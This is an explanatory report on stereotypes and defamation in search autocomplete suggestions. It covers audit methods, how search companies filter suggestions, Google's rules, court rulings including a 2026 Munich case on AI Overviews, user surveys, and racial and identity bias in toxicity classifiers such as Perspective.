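Ha and colleagues conclude that YouTube under-represents minority groups in its suggestions. Their data support this for Asian and Hispanic people but not for Black people, who had almost as many suggestions as white people. The low figure for Hispanic people may also reflect the word "Hispanic" more than the group. Ha and colleagues note that users may prefer "Latino" or "Mexican", terms they did not test.

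The suggestions for Black and white people were similar in number but differed in content. Ha and colleagues sorted 217 of the suggestions into 13 subjects. Those about Black people included all six on personal hygiene, all four on lacking money, all four on laziness or inappropriate behaviour, and nine of the 11 on aggression. White people accounted for 34 of the 47 suggestions about talent, although some of these mocked them, such as "white men can't jump", the title of a 1992 film. More than half of the suggestions based on ethnic humour were about Asian people, and most of those led to videos by one comedian of Chinese and Irish descent.

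Before coding each suggestion, the researchers looked at about ten of the videos it led to, and these sometimes reversed its apparent meaning. "Black woman can't buy a dress" reads like a claim about poverty to a user who sees only the suggestion, but the top video shows shop staff treating a Black customer worse than a white one.

The finding in the hygiene category depends heavily on the coder's judgment. The category includes "how often should a black man wash his hair", and Ha and colleagues accept that such suggestions may come from Black users who want advice on caring for textured hair. They still treat them as possible signs of a stereotype because YouTube suggested questions like this for no other group. Another researcher could reasonably have classified them as practical advice, which would have removed most of the finding because the category contains only six suggestions.

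*TikTok ‘promoted misogyny and negative stereotypes’ in run-up to EU elections* (Thomas, 2024) reports on a study in Finland that found sexist and objectifying TikTok suggestions for female politicians, as well as toxic language about minorities.

### Recursive audits

A single prefix usually brings up ten suggestions at most. That is enough to catch an insult but not a subtler pattern, such as autocomplete linking female politicians to their private lives more often than it does male politicians. A recursive audit collects more data by using each suggestion as a new query. Haak and Schaer adapted the technique from Robertson and colleagues, who used it in 2019 to compare Google and Bing.

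The auditor starts with a root query, such as a politician's name, and records the suggestions. A script then enters each suggestion as a new query, records the new suggestions, and repeats the process to a chosen depth. This produces a tree with the politician's name at the root. Haak and Schaer also entered the name followed by each letter from a to z. With ten suggestions for the name alone and ten for each of the 26 letters, the first level of the tree can hold up to 270 suggestions.

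Some branches of suggestions lead away from the subject, and the auditor has to remove them. One suggestion for Volker Wissing, then a German minister, was "wissing", which is also the name of a town, and every suggestion below it was about the town.

Haak and Schaer built trees eight levels deep for 55 leading German politicians, collecting 21,407 suggestions from Google over two days in February 2022. After they removed the politicians' names and merged duplicates, 8,899 suggestions remained, between 48 and 800 per politician. They then dropped the former minister Gerd Müller because most of his suggestions were about a footballer with the same name. After further cleaning, they had 7,919 suggestions to analyse.

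To find out what the suggestions were about, the researchers turned each one into an embedding and had an algorithm group similar ones. It produced three clusters, which they named politics, locations and personal matters. They then tested whether a politician's gender, age, party or office predicted the share of suggestions in each cluster.

Gender had small effects. It explained 7.4% of the variation between politicians in the share of political suggestions and 9.6% of the variation in the share of locations. Women had more political suggestions and fewer locations than men. For personal matters, where one would expect a stereotype to produce a difference, gender explained only 0.3% of the variation, which is indistinguishable from chance. Whether someone was a current minister explained slightly more of the variation in political suggestions than gender did, at 10.6%.

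Even the two positive results for gender are weak. Researchers commonly accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. The figures were 4.5% for politics and 2.2% for locations. But testing gender against three clusters makes it more likely that at least one result will pass by chance. A common correction for this would lower the limit to about 1.7%, and neither result would meet it.

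The finding on political suggestions also contradicts earlier studies, which looked only at the first list of suggestions for each name and found fewer political ones for women. Haak and Schaer think the top of the tree may differ from its lower levels, or clustering may work badly on such short phrases. They also kept multi-word suggestions, whereas the earlier studies used only single words, so it is hard to tell which change led to the different result.

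A recursive audit shows what a user could find by following suggestions through many levels, not what most users see. Haak and Schaer weighted suggestions on the first and eighth levels equally because they had no data on how far people go. An audit like this could miss a bias that affected only the first list, which everyone sees, because the levels below it add thousands of rarely seen suggestions.

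### Judging whether a suggestion is a problem

In every audit, someone must decide which suggestions are offensive. Olteanu and colleagues ran crowd experiments comparing people's judgments with an inventory of known types of problematic suggestions. They used material from real search logs and covered both common searches and topics that few or no users search for.

They found that some suggestions are problematic only after a particular prefix, which affects how auditors should code them. A coder can learn very little from the word "controlling" alone, but after "why are women so" it is a stereotype. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by giving GPT-4 the whole question. The user's intention is harder to account for, because the queries in an audit come from a script rather than a user.

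The experiments also show a limit of template audits, which test only the prefixes that the auditor thought of. Nearly all of these prefixes name a group. Olteanu and colleagues found that people objected to suggestions in a wide range of situations, many of them hard to foresee. An engine could therefore pass every "why are [group] so" test and still offend users who typed a prefix no auditor had tried.

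### What auditors cannot see from outside

An empty list is the most common sign of suppression in these studies, but it may only mean that few people have typed the query. Liu and colleagues checked the empty lists by hand. Baidu returned them for groups such as boomers, hipsters and blondes, which are probably unfamiliar to many Chinese users. On Google, the groups with empty lists included homeless people and Black Americans, which English speakers certainly search for. Suppression is therefore the more likely explanation for Google, but this conclusion rests on the researchers' sense of what people search for rather than on search counts.

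An empty list can also result from a technical fault. Bing seemed to do relatively well when AlgorithmWatch counted slanderous or false suggestions, but it was slow to load, and some of its suggestions may never have reached the browser. Among the 762 queries for which the engines returned suggestions, Bing gave more slanderous ones than Google.

Lists that do contain suggestions are ambiguous too. Leidinger remembered two completions for Germans, "tall" and "smart". An engine without a filter would show those two words if the query log for this prefix held 50 searches ending in "tall", 40 ending in "smart" and almost nothing else. Users would see the same list if the log also held 90 searches ending in "rude" and 70 ending in "cold", and a filter removed both. An auditor could not tell whether Google had reported what people typed or hidden the most common searches.

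The engine may also have moved "rude" down the list for reasons unrelated to offence. Ha and colleagues cite research by Graham suggesting that search volume matters less than people generally assume, and that some suggestions may not come from past searches at all. Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the inconsistent suggestions come from moderation or from users' behaviour, so they refer only to "potential" moderation.

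Auditors can narrow down why suggestions are missing. If Yahoo completes a prefix and Google does not, a lack of data is unlikely to be the reason, because Google handles far more searches. If "Black Americans" returns nothing but a rarer name for the same group returns a full list, a filter is probably responsible. If repeated audits show that a list disappeared within days of a newspaper report, someone almost certainly removed it. To measure how much a filter removes, researchers would need the query log and a record of the filter's decisions, but search companies rarely share either. AlgorithmWatch sent questions to Google, the Russian search engine Yandex and Verizon, which then owned Yahoo, and none answered.

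Results also go out of date. Leidinger and Rogers ran their searches in 2022, and the Baidu and YouTube searches date from 2023, all before Google introduced AI-powered suggestions in its search box in May 2026. If a language model now writes some of the suggestions, the same prefix may produce different wording each time, in which case auditors would have to enter it many times to learn what users typically see. In *Towards Language Models that benefit us all*, Leidinger (2025) found that language models, like autocomplete, protect some groups much better than others.

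## How search engines filter suggestions, and what the law demands

Search companies try to remove hostile suggestions before anyone sees them. They collect examples of bad suggestions and build filters to catch those and similar ones. Hazen and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, describe the common methods in detail. They write that search engines mostly keep their exact methods secret because people who knew them could evade the filters.

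### How companies find bad suggestions

Google and Bing let users report offensive suggestions and usually remove the reported ones quickly. But users have to see a suggestion before they can report it, and they tend to report the most conspicuous cases. Reports can also bias a filter politically. If most of a search engine's users favour one party, they will report insults to its politicians more often than insults to their opponents. Moderators who delete only what users report will then protect one side better. Hazen and colleagues recommend also updating the detection model so that it catches the same insult about anyone.

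Some companies employ red teams, independent workers who probe the search box to find bad suggestions before users do. A red team can discover a kind of problem that the designers never considered, but only if one of its members thinks to test for it. A team with no Irish members, for example, could easily overlook "black and tan".

Templates make it easier to search the query log. Engineers replace every name with a placeholder, so thousands of queries collapse into one pattern, such as "is [person] stupid". People then label the most common patterns, which quickly reveals the words users choose for insults. Templates can also uncover unexpected targets. Researchers who searched for the pattern "I" followed by an intensifier, a verb of hatred and a target found "I really hate educated women". Common templates miss insults with unusual sentence structures.

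Engineers can use embeddings to find insults that share no words with the known ones. They train the embeddings on clicks, so queries that lead people to click on similar pages end up close together, and then inspect the queries nearest to known bad ones. The results depend on the starting examples, so this method may miss a different kind of problem that lies far from all of them.

In active learning, a detection model selects, from a large set of unlabelled queries, those whose labels would improve it most, typically the ones it classifies with the lowest confidence. People label these, engineers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats. This saves a lot of labour, but a model that classifies an unfamiliar insult as harmless with high confidence is unlikely to select it for review.

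Companies can also check the results a query returns. Hazen and colleagues argue that a search engine should never suggest a query whose results include sites that incite violence or spread malware, even if the wording is innocent. This check could have caught the question about the Holocaust that led to a neo-Nazi website. But manipulators can cause it to block a harmless query by pushing bad sites into the results.

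### How filters suppress them

The simplest filter is a blocklist of offensive words, which withholds any suggestion that contains one. Hazen and colleagues show its main weakness with the word "scum". Blocking the word stops "[person] is scum" but also "what is pond scum", an ordinary question about algae, while leaving it off the list lets both through. Blocklists therefore work best for terms that are offensive in nearly every context. They also miss altered spellings, such as "[person] is an eediot", which appears in Bing's log.

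A blocklist of whole queries avoids the pond scum mistake because it blocks only the exact queries on it. Moderators can add a query as soon as someone reports it, and the query stays blocked even if an updated detection model would let it through. But they have to add a separate entry to block the same insult about another person, or a slightly longer version of the original query.

A grammar covers many such variations with one rule. It combines software that recognises people's names, a list of derogatory expressions and a set of sentence patterns, such as "why is [person] so [insult]". "[Person] is scum" fits a pattern, but "what is pond scum" does not, because "pond" is not a person. Search queries average four or five words, so a modest number of patterns can catch the most common insults with few mistakes. The grammar misses longer or rarer phrasings, and somebody has to keep adding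 rules.

Trained detectors are classifiers that learn from queries people have labelled as acceptable or not. They can use the whole query, so they can learn that "scum" is harmless after "pond", and they recognise phrasings that no rule anticipated. Hazen and colleagues cite research in which such models caught more bad queries than grammars did but also raised more false alarms. Some detectors raise false alarms more often on queries about the groups they are supposed to protect.

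The table shows what each filter would probably do with three queries, one of them deliberately misspelled. A detector's actual behaviour would depend on its training data.

| Filter | "[person] is scum" | "what is pond scum" | "[person] is skum" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word blocklist with "scum" on it | Removed | Wrongly removed | Missed |
| Whole-query blocklist | Removed once listed | Shown | Missed until listed |
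| Grammar | Removed | Shown | Missed unless its word list has the misspelling |
| Trained detector | Usually removed | Usually shown | Sometimes removed |

Some harmless queries look like insults to people who don't recognize the reference. "Stupid girl jennifer nettles" is a search for a song by that singer, and "judd apatow sick in the head" is a search for a book by the film director. "Prince william trash" probably comes from residents of Prince William County, Virginia, looking for rubbish collection. A search engine can avoid blocking such queries by checking them against a database of titles, places and businesses.

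Conversely, filters can miss harmful labels that are not rude in themselves. Most would pass "[Person] is a communist" because it contains no insult, but it can be a political smear if false. Hazen and colleagues would treat "was woodrow wilson a racist" differently from a similar query about a living person, because people who search for it are more likely to be interested in history than in defaming him.

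When a filter removes a bad suggestion, the next query on the list moves up, and it may be an insult that the filter does not recognise. Search engines can prevent this with an N-strike rule, which withholds every suggestion for a prefix if the filter recognises at least N bad ones at the top of the unfiltered list. Suppose that N is three and that the top ten queries include four insults the filter recognises, two it misses and four harmless queries. The rule would withhold all ten, whereas the filter alone would let through the two missed insults along with the harmless queries. If the filter recognised only two of the six insults, the rule would not apply and users would see the other four insults.

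Hazen and colleagues observed that neither Google nor Bing gave any suggestions for "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are", prefixes that had once produced highly inappropriate suggestions. Either an N-strike rule or a block on those exact prefixes would explain this.

Removing only the insults from a list of suggestions can also mislead. In an example from Hazen and colleagues, the suggestions after "[person] is" begin with "a liar", "a joke" and "evil". After a filter removes the insults, the list begins with "back", "right" and "awesome", which makes a divisive public figure look widely admired. Showing only neutral queries would avoid this, but it would also remove harmless praise.

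### Filtering suggestions that a model writes

A language model that writes new suggestions can produce an insult that appears in no query log, and checking its output with a separate model adds a delay. *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that avoids the delay by training the model to reject its own bad suggestions. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, uses it for hundreds of millions of people.

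During training, the model writes several completions for a prefix, and a separate detector sorts them from best to worst. If some score below a threshold, the training program inserts a special marker, meaning "reject", between the acceptable and unacceptable completions. The model then learns to give acceptable completions a higher probability than the marker, and the marker a higher probability than unacceptable ones. For one completion of each kind, the loss is:

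loss = −log σ(log P(good) − log P(reject)) − log σ(log P(reject) − log P(bad))

Here P is the probability the model assigns, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model ranks the good completion further above the marker and the bad one further below it. When someone uses the search box, the system discards every completion the model ranks below the marker, so it doesn't need to run a separate detector.

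The designers wanted the system to correct typing errors, suggesting "fruit strawberry" for "fruit strwab", but to show nothing for sexual or politically sensitive prefixes. The paper groups politically sensitive prefixes with toxic ones, so the same training method can suppress a slur or a legitimate political question, depending on what the people who label the detector's examples mark as unacceptable.

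### Google's rules since 2016

In June 2016 Google began applying a general rule to filter offensive completions of any person's name, according to *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*. That December it responded to one embarrassing example by removing the suggestion "are jews evil", but many similar suggestions still appeared two years later.

By 2018 Google had rules against hateful, violent, dangerous and sexually explicit suggestions, as well as spam and searches closely associated with piracy. It also removed suggestions in response to valid legal requests. Search Engine Land's *Google expanding types of predictions they remove from autocomplete* reports that the company then widened two of these rules. The hate rule had covered attacks based on race, religion and similar characteristics. Google extended it to hateful or prejudiced suggestions that target people on other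 grounds, which would include insults aimed at landlords or vegans. It also extended the violence rule to suggestions that glorify or trivialise atrocities or disparage their victims.

Google allowed exceptions where there was a compelling public interest. It also allowed sensitive song lyrics and book titles if the suggestion included a word such as "lyrics" or "book". For example, "stupid girl lyrics" could stay because "lyrics" makes the purpose clear.

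Google now has four rules specifically for autocomplete, in addition to its general content bans. One covers elections and bars suggestions that take a position for or against a politician or party, or make claims about the integrity of the vote. Another covers health and bars potentially dangerous medical claims.

The rule on named people bars suggestions that link them to "potentially disparaging or sensitive terms", which can include an embarrassing search even if it is accurate. The rule on "serious malevolent acts" bars accusing individuals or groups of such acts unless the accusations have well-established or expert support. A suggestion that a religious minority had secretly carried out a terrorist attack would break this rule. "Why are women so controlling" accuses nobody of a serious act, so Google would have to remove it under the broader ban on hateful content.

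Automated systems apply the rules first. If they miss a suggestion that breaks the rules, Google's staff remove it and close variations of it. Google may make exceptions for educational, historical or artistic material and for suggestions that help people follow current events. These exceptions reduce wrongful removals, but they make it hard for an outsider to tell whether Google allowed a suggestion deliberately or missed it.

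### The missing suggestions about Donald Trump

On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Afterwards, people who began typing a search about the attack found that Google did not suggest searches about it. Senator Roger Marshall wrote to the company on 31 July to ask why, and Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president for government affairs, replied on 12 August.

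Isakowitz explained that Google's systems block suggestions about hypothetical violence against current political figures. The filter had not changed after the assassination attempt on Trump, so it still treated suggestions about the attempt as hypothetical. Marshall had also asked about President Truman, and Isakowitz wrote that the rule did not apply to Truman because he is a historical figure. Isakowitz conceded that the "out-of-date systems" had served users badly, and said Google was improving the systems instead of fixing individual suggestions by hand.

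Users had also complained that "President Donald" brought up no relevant suggestions. Isakowitz attributed this to a separate bug that also affected the prefix "vice president k" and searches for other former presidents, including Barack Obama.

Google's explanation is plausible. A filter that blocks a whole category of violence would suppress these suggestions without anyone intending to hide the news, and a bug that also affected Obama is poor evidence of bias against Republicans. But the letter is Google's own account. It includes screenshots but no query logs or records of the filter's decisions, so nobody outside the company can confirm the cause.

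Google's published rules already allowed exceptions for current events, so they did not require the company to withhold these suggestions. The automated filter was out of date. Hazen and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a search engine might recognise when a query refers to a current story and temporarily allow it. They were thinking of offensive remarks by prominent people, but the same approach could have worked here. However, false rumours also spread in the hours after an attack, and this approach could let unconfirmed ones into autocomplete, which Google tries to prevent.

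Users could still type the full query and get the usual results, so they only had to spend a few more seconds typing. The damage to trust may have been greater, because the suggestions disappeared less than four months before a presidential election.

### Court rulings on suggestions about people and firms

Courts have mostly considered a different failure, in which autocomplete links a named person or company with a crime or scandal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice issued the most detailed of the early rulings on 14 May 2013. The claimants were a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics, and its founder, identified in the judgment as R.S. In May 2010 he found that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He said he had no connection with either and that no search result showed one.

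Two courts in Cologne dismissed the case. The appeal court held that the suggestions indicated only that other people had searched for those words together, or that the words appeared on linked pages. It ruled that the claimants had to accept this because it was true. The court's reasoning was essentially Google's defence that suggestions reflect real searches.

The Federal Court of Justice rejected that reading. The judges reasoned that because Google designs autocomplete to offer helpful suggestions, users expect the added word to relate to the name, or at least think it possible. The suggestions therefore implied a factual connection between R.S. and fraud.

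The court also held that the suggestions were Google's own content, since Google's program had combined the words. Google therefore could not use the legal protection for companies that merely store or transmit other people's material. But the court did not make Google liable for every false suggestion, because checking them all in advance would make the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. Advance filters might still be necessary in some areas, such as child pornography. Google's duty to check begins when it learns of a violation, and it must then prevent such violations in future. The judges assumed for the appeal that R.S.'s denials were true, and sent the case back to Cologne.

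A whole-query blocklist suits this duty well because it can permanently block a particular pairing as soon as the person complains. However, the victim has to discover the suggestion first, and many people may have seen it by then.

French and Italian courts had already rejected the argument that users alone were responsible. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* recounts that in 2010 a French appeal court ordered Google to stop adding "arnaque" (scam) to the name of a distance-learning college. Google blamed its users' searches, but the court held it responsible for its system's suggestions. IAPP's *Italy the Google Suggest case* (2011) reports that on 31 March 2011 the Court of Milan held Google liable for defaming a man who sold courses in personal finance. Google had linked his name with the Italian words for "con man" and "fraud". His lawyer argued that Google should have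 filtered such words in advance, a general duty that the German court later declined to impose.

In a case reported in 2012, a Japanese court ordered Google to disable suggestions that linked a man to crimes he had not committed. He said the suggestions had prevented him from finding work, a more concrete harm than damage to reputation alone. Later rulings may have changed the law in France, Italy or Japan since these early orders.

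Elsewhere, courts let claims proceed without finally deciding them. In 2014 a Hong Kong judge allowed a tycoon to sue Google and observed that the company was able to censor material, according to Claims Journal's *Tycoon Can Sue Google Over Autocomplete Rules Hong Kong Court* (2014). In 2018 the High Court of Australia found it "strongly arguable" that Google publishes its search results. A lower court had gone further, ruling that Google also publishes autocomplete predictions but will almost always have a defence until someone complains. *Google's loss in online defamation case Trkulja v Google* (Sookman, 2018) quotes the High Court's criticism of that court for settling those questions at such an early stage.

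### From suggested questions to generated answers

A Munich case in 2026 involved both autocomplete and an AI-generated answer. When users typed the name of a publishing house, Google suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", meaning a scam. Users who searched for that combination saw an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary above the search results. It began by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, and connected it with other firms, although none of the linked pages did so.

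The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February. Google referred them to an online form, which they filled in, and on 24 February it asked for more information. They had found a similar overview still on display on 10 February. On 28 May the regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

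Google relied on the 2013 autocomplete ruling, but the court held that an AI Overview goes much further than a suggestion because it formulates an answer instead of offering words for a question. Google could also have compared the answer with its source pages. The court added that victims might have no remedy if Google had to act only on obvious violations, because they could not sue the linked websites over statements those websites never made.

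The court also considered the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Under certain conditions, the Act protects companies from liability for content that other people provide. The judges held that this protection did not apply to a statement Google's own AI had generated, and that the Act allows national courts to order a company to stop an infringement. The decision is a preliminary injunction, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reported in July that Google intended to appeal.

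The claimants objected to the overview, so the ruling does not change the notice rule for suggestions. It also leaves open how a court would treat suggestions written by a language model, which Google may now show in its redesigned search box. These would still usually be questions, which favours the notice rule. But if no user had ever typed a suggestion, Google would have composed the wording itself, as it did with the overview.

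In a related US case, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck in July 2026 to pursue a defamation claim against Google over false statements by its former chatbot Bard, according to Claims Journal (2026). The decision does not establish that Google is liable, and it concerns a chatbot's answers rather than search suggestions.

### Why groups have weaker legal protection

Defamation law works best when the offending words identify the person suing. The Munich court held that the two publishers could sue because the overviews named them. A woman who objects to the suggestion "why are women so controlling" cannot claim that it identifies her, because it refers to billions of women.

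A claim about a group is also harder to prove false. R.S. could deny a link with fraud, and the German court gave great weight to the fact that the link was false. Evidence cannot refute "controlling" in the same way, because the word is as much an opinion as a statement of fact. Even if one woman persuaded Google to remove the suggestion, Google would be applying its content policy, not recognizing a personal right to removal.

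The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists a news report about a French lawsuit over allegedly antisemitic search suggestions. Hate speech laws may cover the worst examples, but Hazen and colleagues note that definitions of hate speech vary widely between countries. Many stereotypes, such as the suggestion that girls should play softball, are too mild for any of these laws to cover.

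The Digital Services Act instead requires the largest search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to the right not to suffer discrimination. These risks could include stereotypes that no individual could challenge in a defamation case. But this duty does not give the people concerned a right to have a particular suggestion removed. For most stereotypes, groups still depend largely on the search companies' own policies. Auditors found that Google applied its policies much less thoroughly to age and gender than to religion or sexual orientation.

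### What users want

User surveys are a useful check on these policies, but the available evidence is limited. For *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023), Urman, Hannak and Makhortykh surveyed 398 American adults in August 2022, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. They asked whether search engines should label offensive or misleading websites, move them down the results or remove them.

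| Measure | Offensive content: support | Offensive content: oppose | Misleading content: support | Misleading content: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform users with a label | 85% | 8% | 84% | 10% |
| Show it lower in the results | 54% | 32% | 64% | 22% |
| Remove it | 43% | 41% | 58% | 30% |

Respondents were almost evenly divided over removing offensive results. Men were more likely than women to oppose moving them down the page, and white respondents were more likely than others to oppose removing them. Urman and colleagues suggest that women and non-white people may favour stronger measures because they encounter more abuse online, but the survey did not test this explanation. Respondents who believed search engines were independent of political and commercial pressure were more willing to accept both measures.

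These figures do not apply directly to autocomplete. People might accept the removal of suggestions more readily than the removal of websites, because removing a suggestion leaves the search results unchanged. A warning label would also work less well for suggestions, because users would read the insult along with the warning. The survey's wording may also have affected the answers, since it asked about content that "some users can find offensive or disturbing", which covers much milder material than slurs.

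Shagun Jhaver, a researcher at Rutgers University, interviewed 20 regular search users about search suggestions. According to his summary for Information Matters, participants broadly agreed that search engines should remove at least the plainly inappropriate ones, such as those that lead to illegal content. They also wanted action on fake news and stereotypes about identity, but struggled to say where the limits should be. The study is too small to show how common these concerns are.

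All the participants found the tools for reporting suggestions hard to find. They wanted updates on their reports, explanations of the decisions and access to the sources behind each suggestion. Such openness would have helped in the Trump dispute, but manipulators could also use detailed explanations to avoid the filters.

Participants also often asked for personal controls, such as blocking words of their choice. These controls would let people apply different standards without a search company choosing one for everybody. But they would do little about representational harm, because if a woman blocked an insulting suggestion about women, everyone else could still see it.

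## When toxicity classifiers penalise the groups they should protect

Toxicity classifiers, which websites use to moderate comments, can mistake harmless talk about a minority for abuse. Some of the detectors that filter search suggestions make the same mistake. The error usually starts in the labelled examples used to train the classifier.

### How an identity word becomes a sign of abuse

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) worked with 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Comments counted as toxic if they were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Early classifiers trained on this data gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity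 score.

An invented set of 10,000 training comments shows how this can happen.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with the word "gay" | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All other comments | 940 | 8,960 | 9.5% |

A model whose only input is whether a comment contains the word would do best by scoring the first row 0.60 and the second 0.095. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag all 100 comments with the word, including the 40 harmless ones. Judged by the labels, this is better than flagging none of them, which would cause 60 mistakes instead of 40.

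Real models also use the rest of the comment, so they could learn that the word is harmless in most sentences. But they need enough harmless examples to learn this, and 40 comments on assorted subjects may be too few.

The Wikipedia data was lopsided in much the same way. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then roughly 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic. "Homosexual" was four times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, and "queer" five times, while "feminist" was equally common in both. This imbalance could arise even if the raters made no mistakes, because people often used these words to insult each other. The classifier overgeneralised from that pattern.

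### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the affected words. In the invented table, adding another 500 harmless comments with "gay" would reduce the toxic share of comments containing that word to 60 in 600, or 10%, about the same as for other comments. The researchers actually added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless because they came from published text. They checked 1,000 passages and confirmed that 99.5% were harmless. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length.

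To test the new classifier, they put a wide range of identity terms into sentence templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]". This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, in which only the identity term changed between versions of the same template. They could then calculate a false positive rate for each term:

false positive rate = harmless sentences with the term that the classifier flags ÷ all harmless sentences with the term

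Dixon and colleagues added up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total would be zero if every term had the same rate. It fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. A control model trained with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages scored 77.72, so the improvement did not come simply from having more data. The total for false negatives, which are toxic sentences that the classifier misses, also fell, from 36.73 to 30.73. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

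These totals are hard to interpret because a single model tested on about 50 terms could not score above 50. The published figures presumably combine the ten training runs of each model. If so, the average gap in false positive rates fell from about 15 percentage points to just under 11. That is an improvement, but large differences between terms remained, even on very simple sentences. The method also helps only with words that the engineers thought to put on their list.

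### Measuring bias without choosing a threshold

Error rates depend on the threshold, which varies between websites, so researchers also use the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier that scores every toxic comment above every harmless one has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

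Calculating the AUC for each group alone can hide bias, because a classifier may rank the comments about a group perfectly while scoring all of them too high. Dixon and colleagues tried to solve this with a "pinned AUC", calculated on comments about one group mixed with an equal number from the whole collection. Several of the same researchers later found that pinned AUC also changes with the share of toxic comments in each group, which makes comparisons unreliable.

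In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues replaced an earlier metric with three AUCs that compare comments mentioning a group with all other comments, called the background. Suppose two harmless background comments score 0.1 and 0.3, and two toxic ones score 0.6 and 0.8. Two harmless comments that mention the group score 0.5 and 0.7, and two toxic ones score 0.85 and 0.95.

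| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | Value here | Likely problem if low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Group | Group | 1.00 | Poor separation within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Group | 0.75 | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Group | Background | 1.00 | False negatives for the group |

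The second value is 0.75 because in one of the four possible pairs, a harmless comment about the group scores higher (0.7) than a toxic background comment (0.6). Any single threshold low enough to flag the toxic comment will also flag the harmless one.

Smaller shifts in the scores may leave every pair in the right order. To detect them, Borkan and colleagues defined the average equality gap, which compares toxic comments only with toxic comments, and harmless only with harmless. For toxic comments, the gap is the probability that a comment about the group outscores one from the background, minus one half. A gap of zero means no overall shift. In the example, both toxic comments about the group outscore both from the background, so the gap is 0.5, the maximum.

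### Dialect and the people who label

Rebalancing works when the sample is lopsided but the labels are right, whereas with dialect the labels themselves may be wrong. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They used a program that estimates from a tweet's words whether it is in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, though many do not use it or use it only in some situations. In one collection, of about 25,000 tweets, the dialect had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive", where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

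A classifier trained on that collection wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. Its overall accuracy was still higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is probably because raters had labelled most tweets in that dialect offensive, so a classifier that guessed "offensive" usually matched their labels. The false positive rate may understate the problem, because when a rater wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the test counted this as a correct detection.

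Sap and colleagues then tested whether prompting raters to consider dialect or race changed their labels. They collected five ratings per tweet for 1,351 tweets in each of three conditions, using different raters in each. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat dialect as a sign of the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, raters judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings when they saw only the tweet, 33.1% in the dialect condition and 30.1% in the race condition.

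The raters' judgments clearly depended on what they knew about the author, but it is less clear which judgments were right. Three quarters of all the raters were white, and some raters may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. When raters were asked whether a tweet offended them personally, those who saw the dialect answered much as the control group did. Only the instruction about race made a statistically significant difference, reducing "yes" answers from 26.9% to 18.0%.

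For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found racial bias in all five. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A classifier trained on their labels can learn to over-flag African American English and miss anti-Black language.

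Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that toxic-bert, a popular open model, still gave African American English average toxicity scores 1.8 times as high as standard American English, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. Ratios like these can exaggerate the practical effect, because a score that rises from 0.01 to 0.088 remains far below most thresholds for flagging text.

### The end of the Perspective API

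The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. Other companies' software sends text to the Perspective API, which returns scores between 0 and 1. Publishers including the *New York Times* used it, and by February 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will close after 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

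Researchers also relied on Perspective, and its errors spread into their work. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Some developers had used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data. Because Perspective flagged African American English and writing by gay and transgender people too often, this filtering removed a disproportionate amount of harmless text from those communities. Others then used Perspective to grade the finished models, a test that could not show what the filter had wrongly removed.

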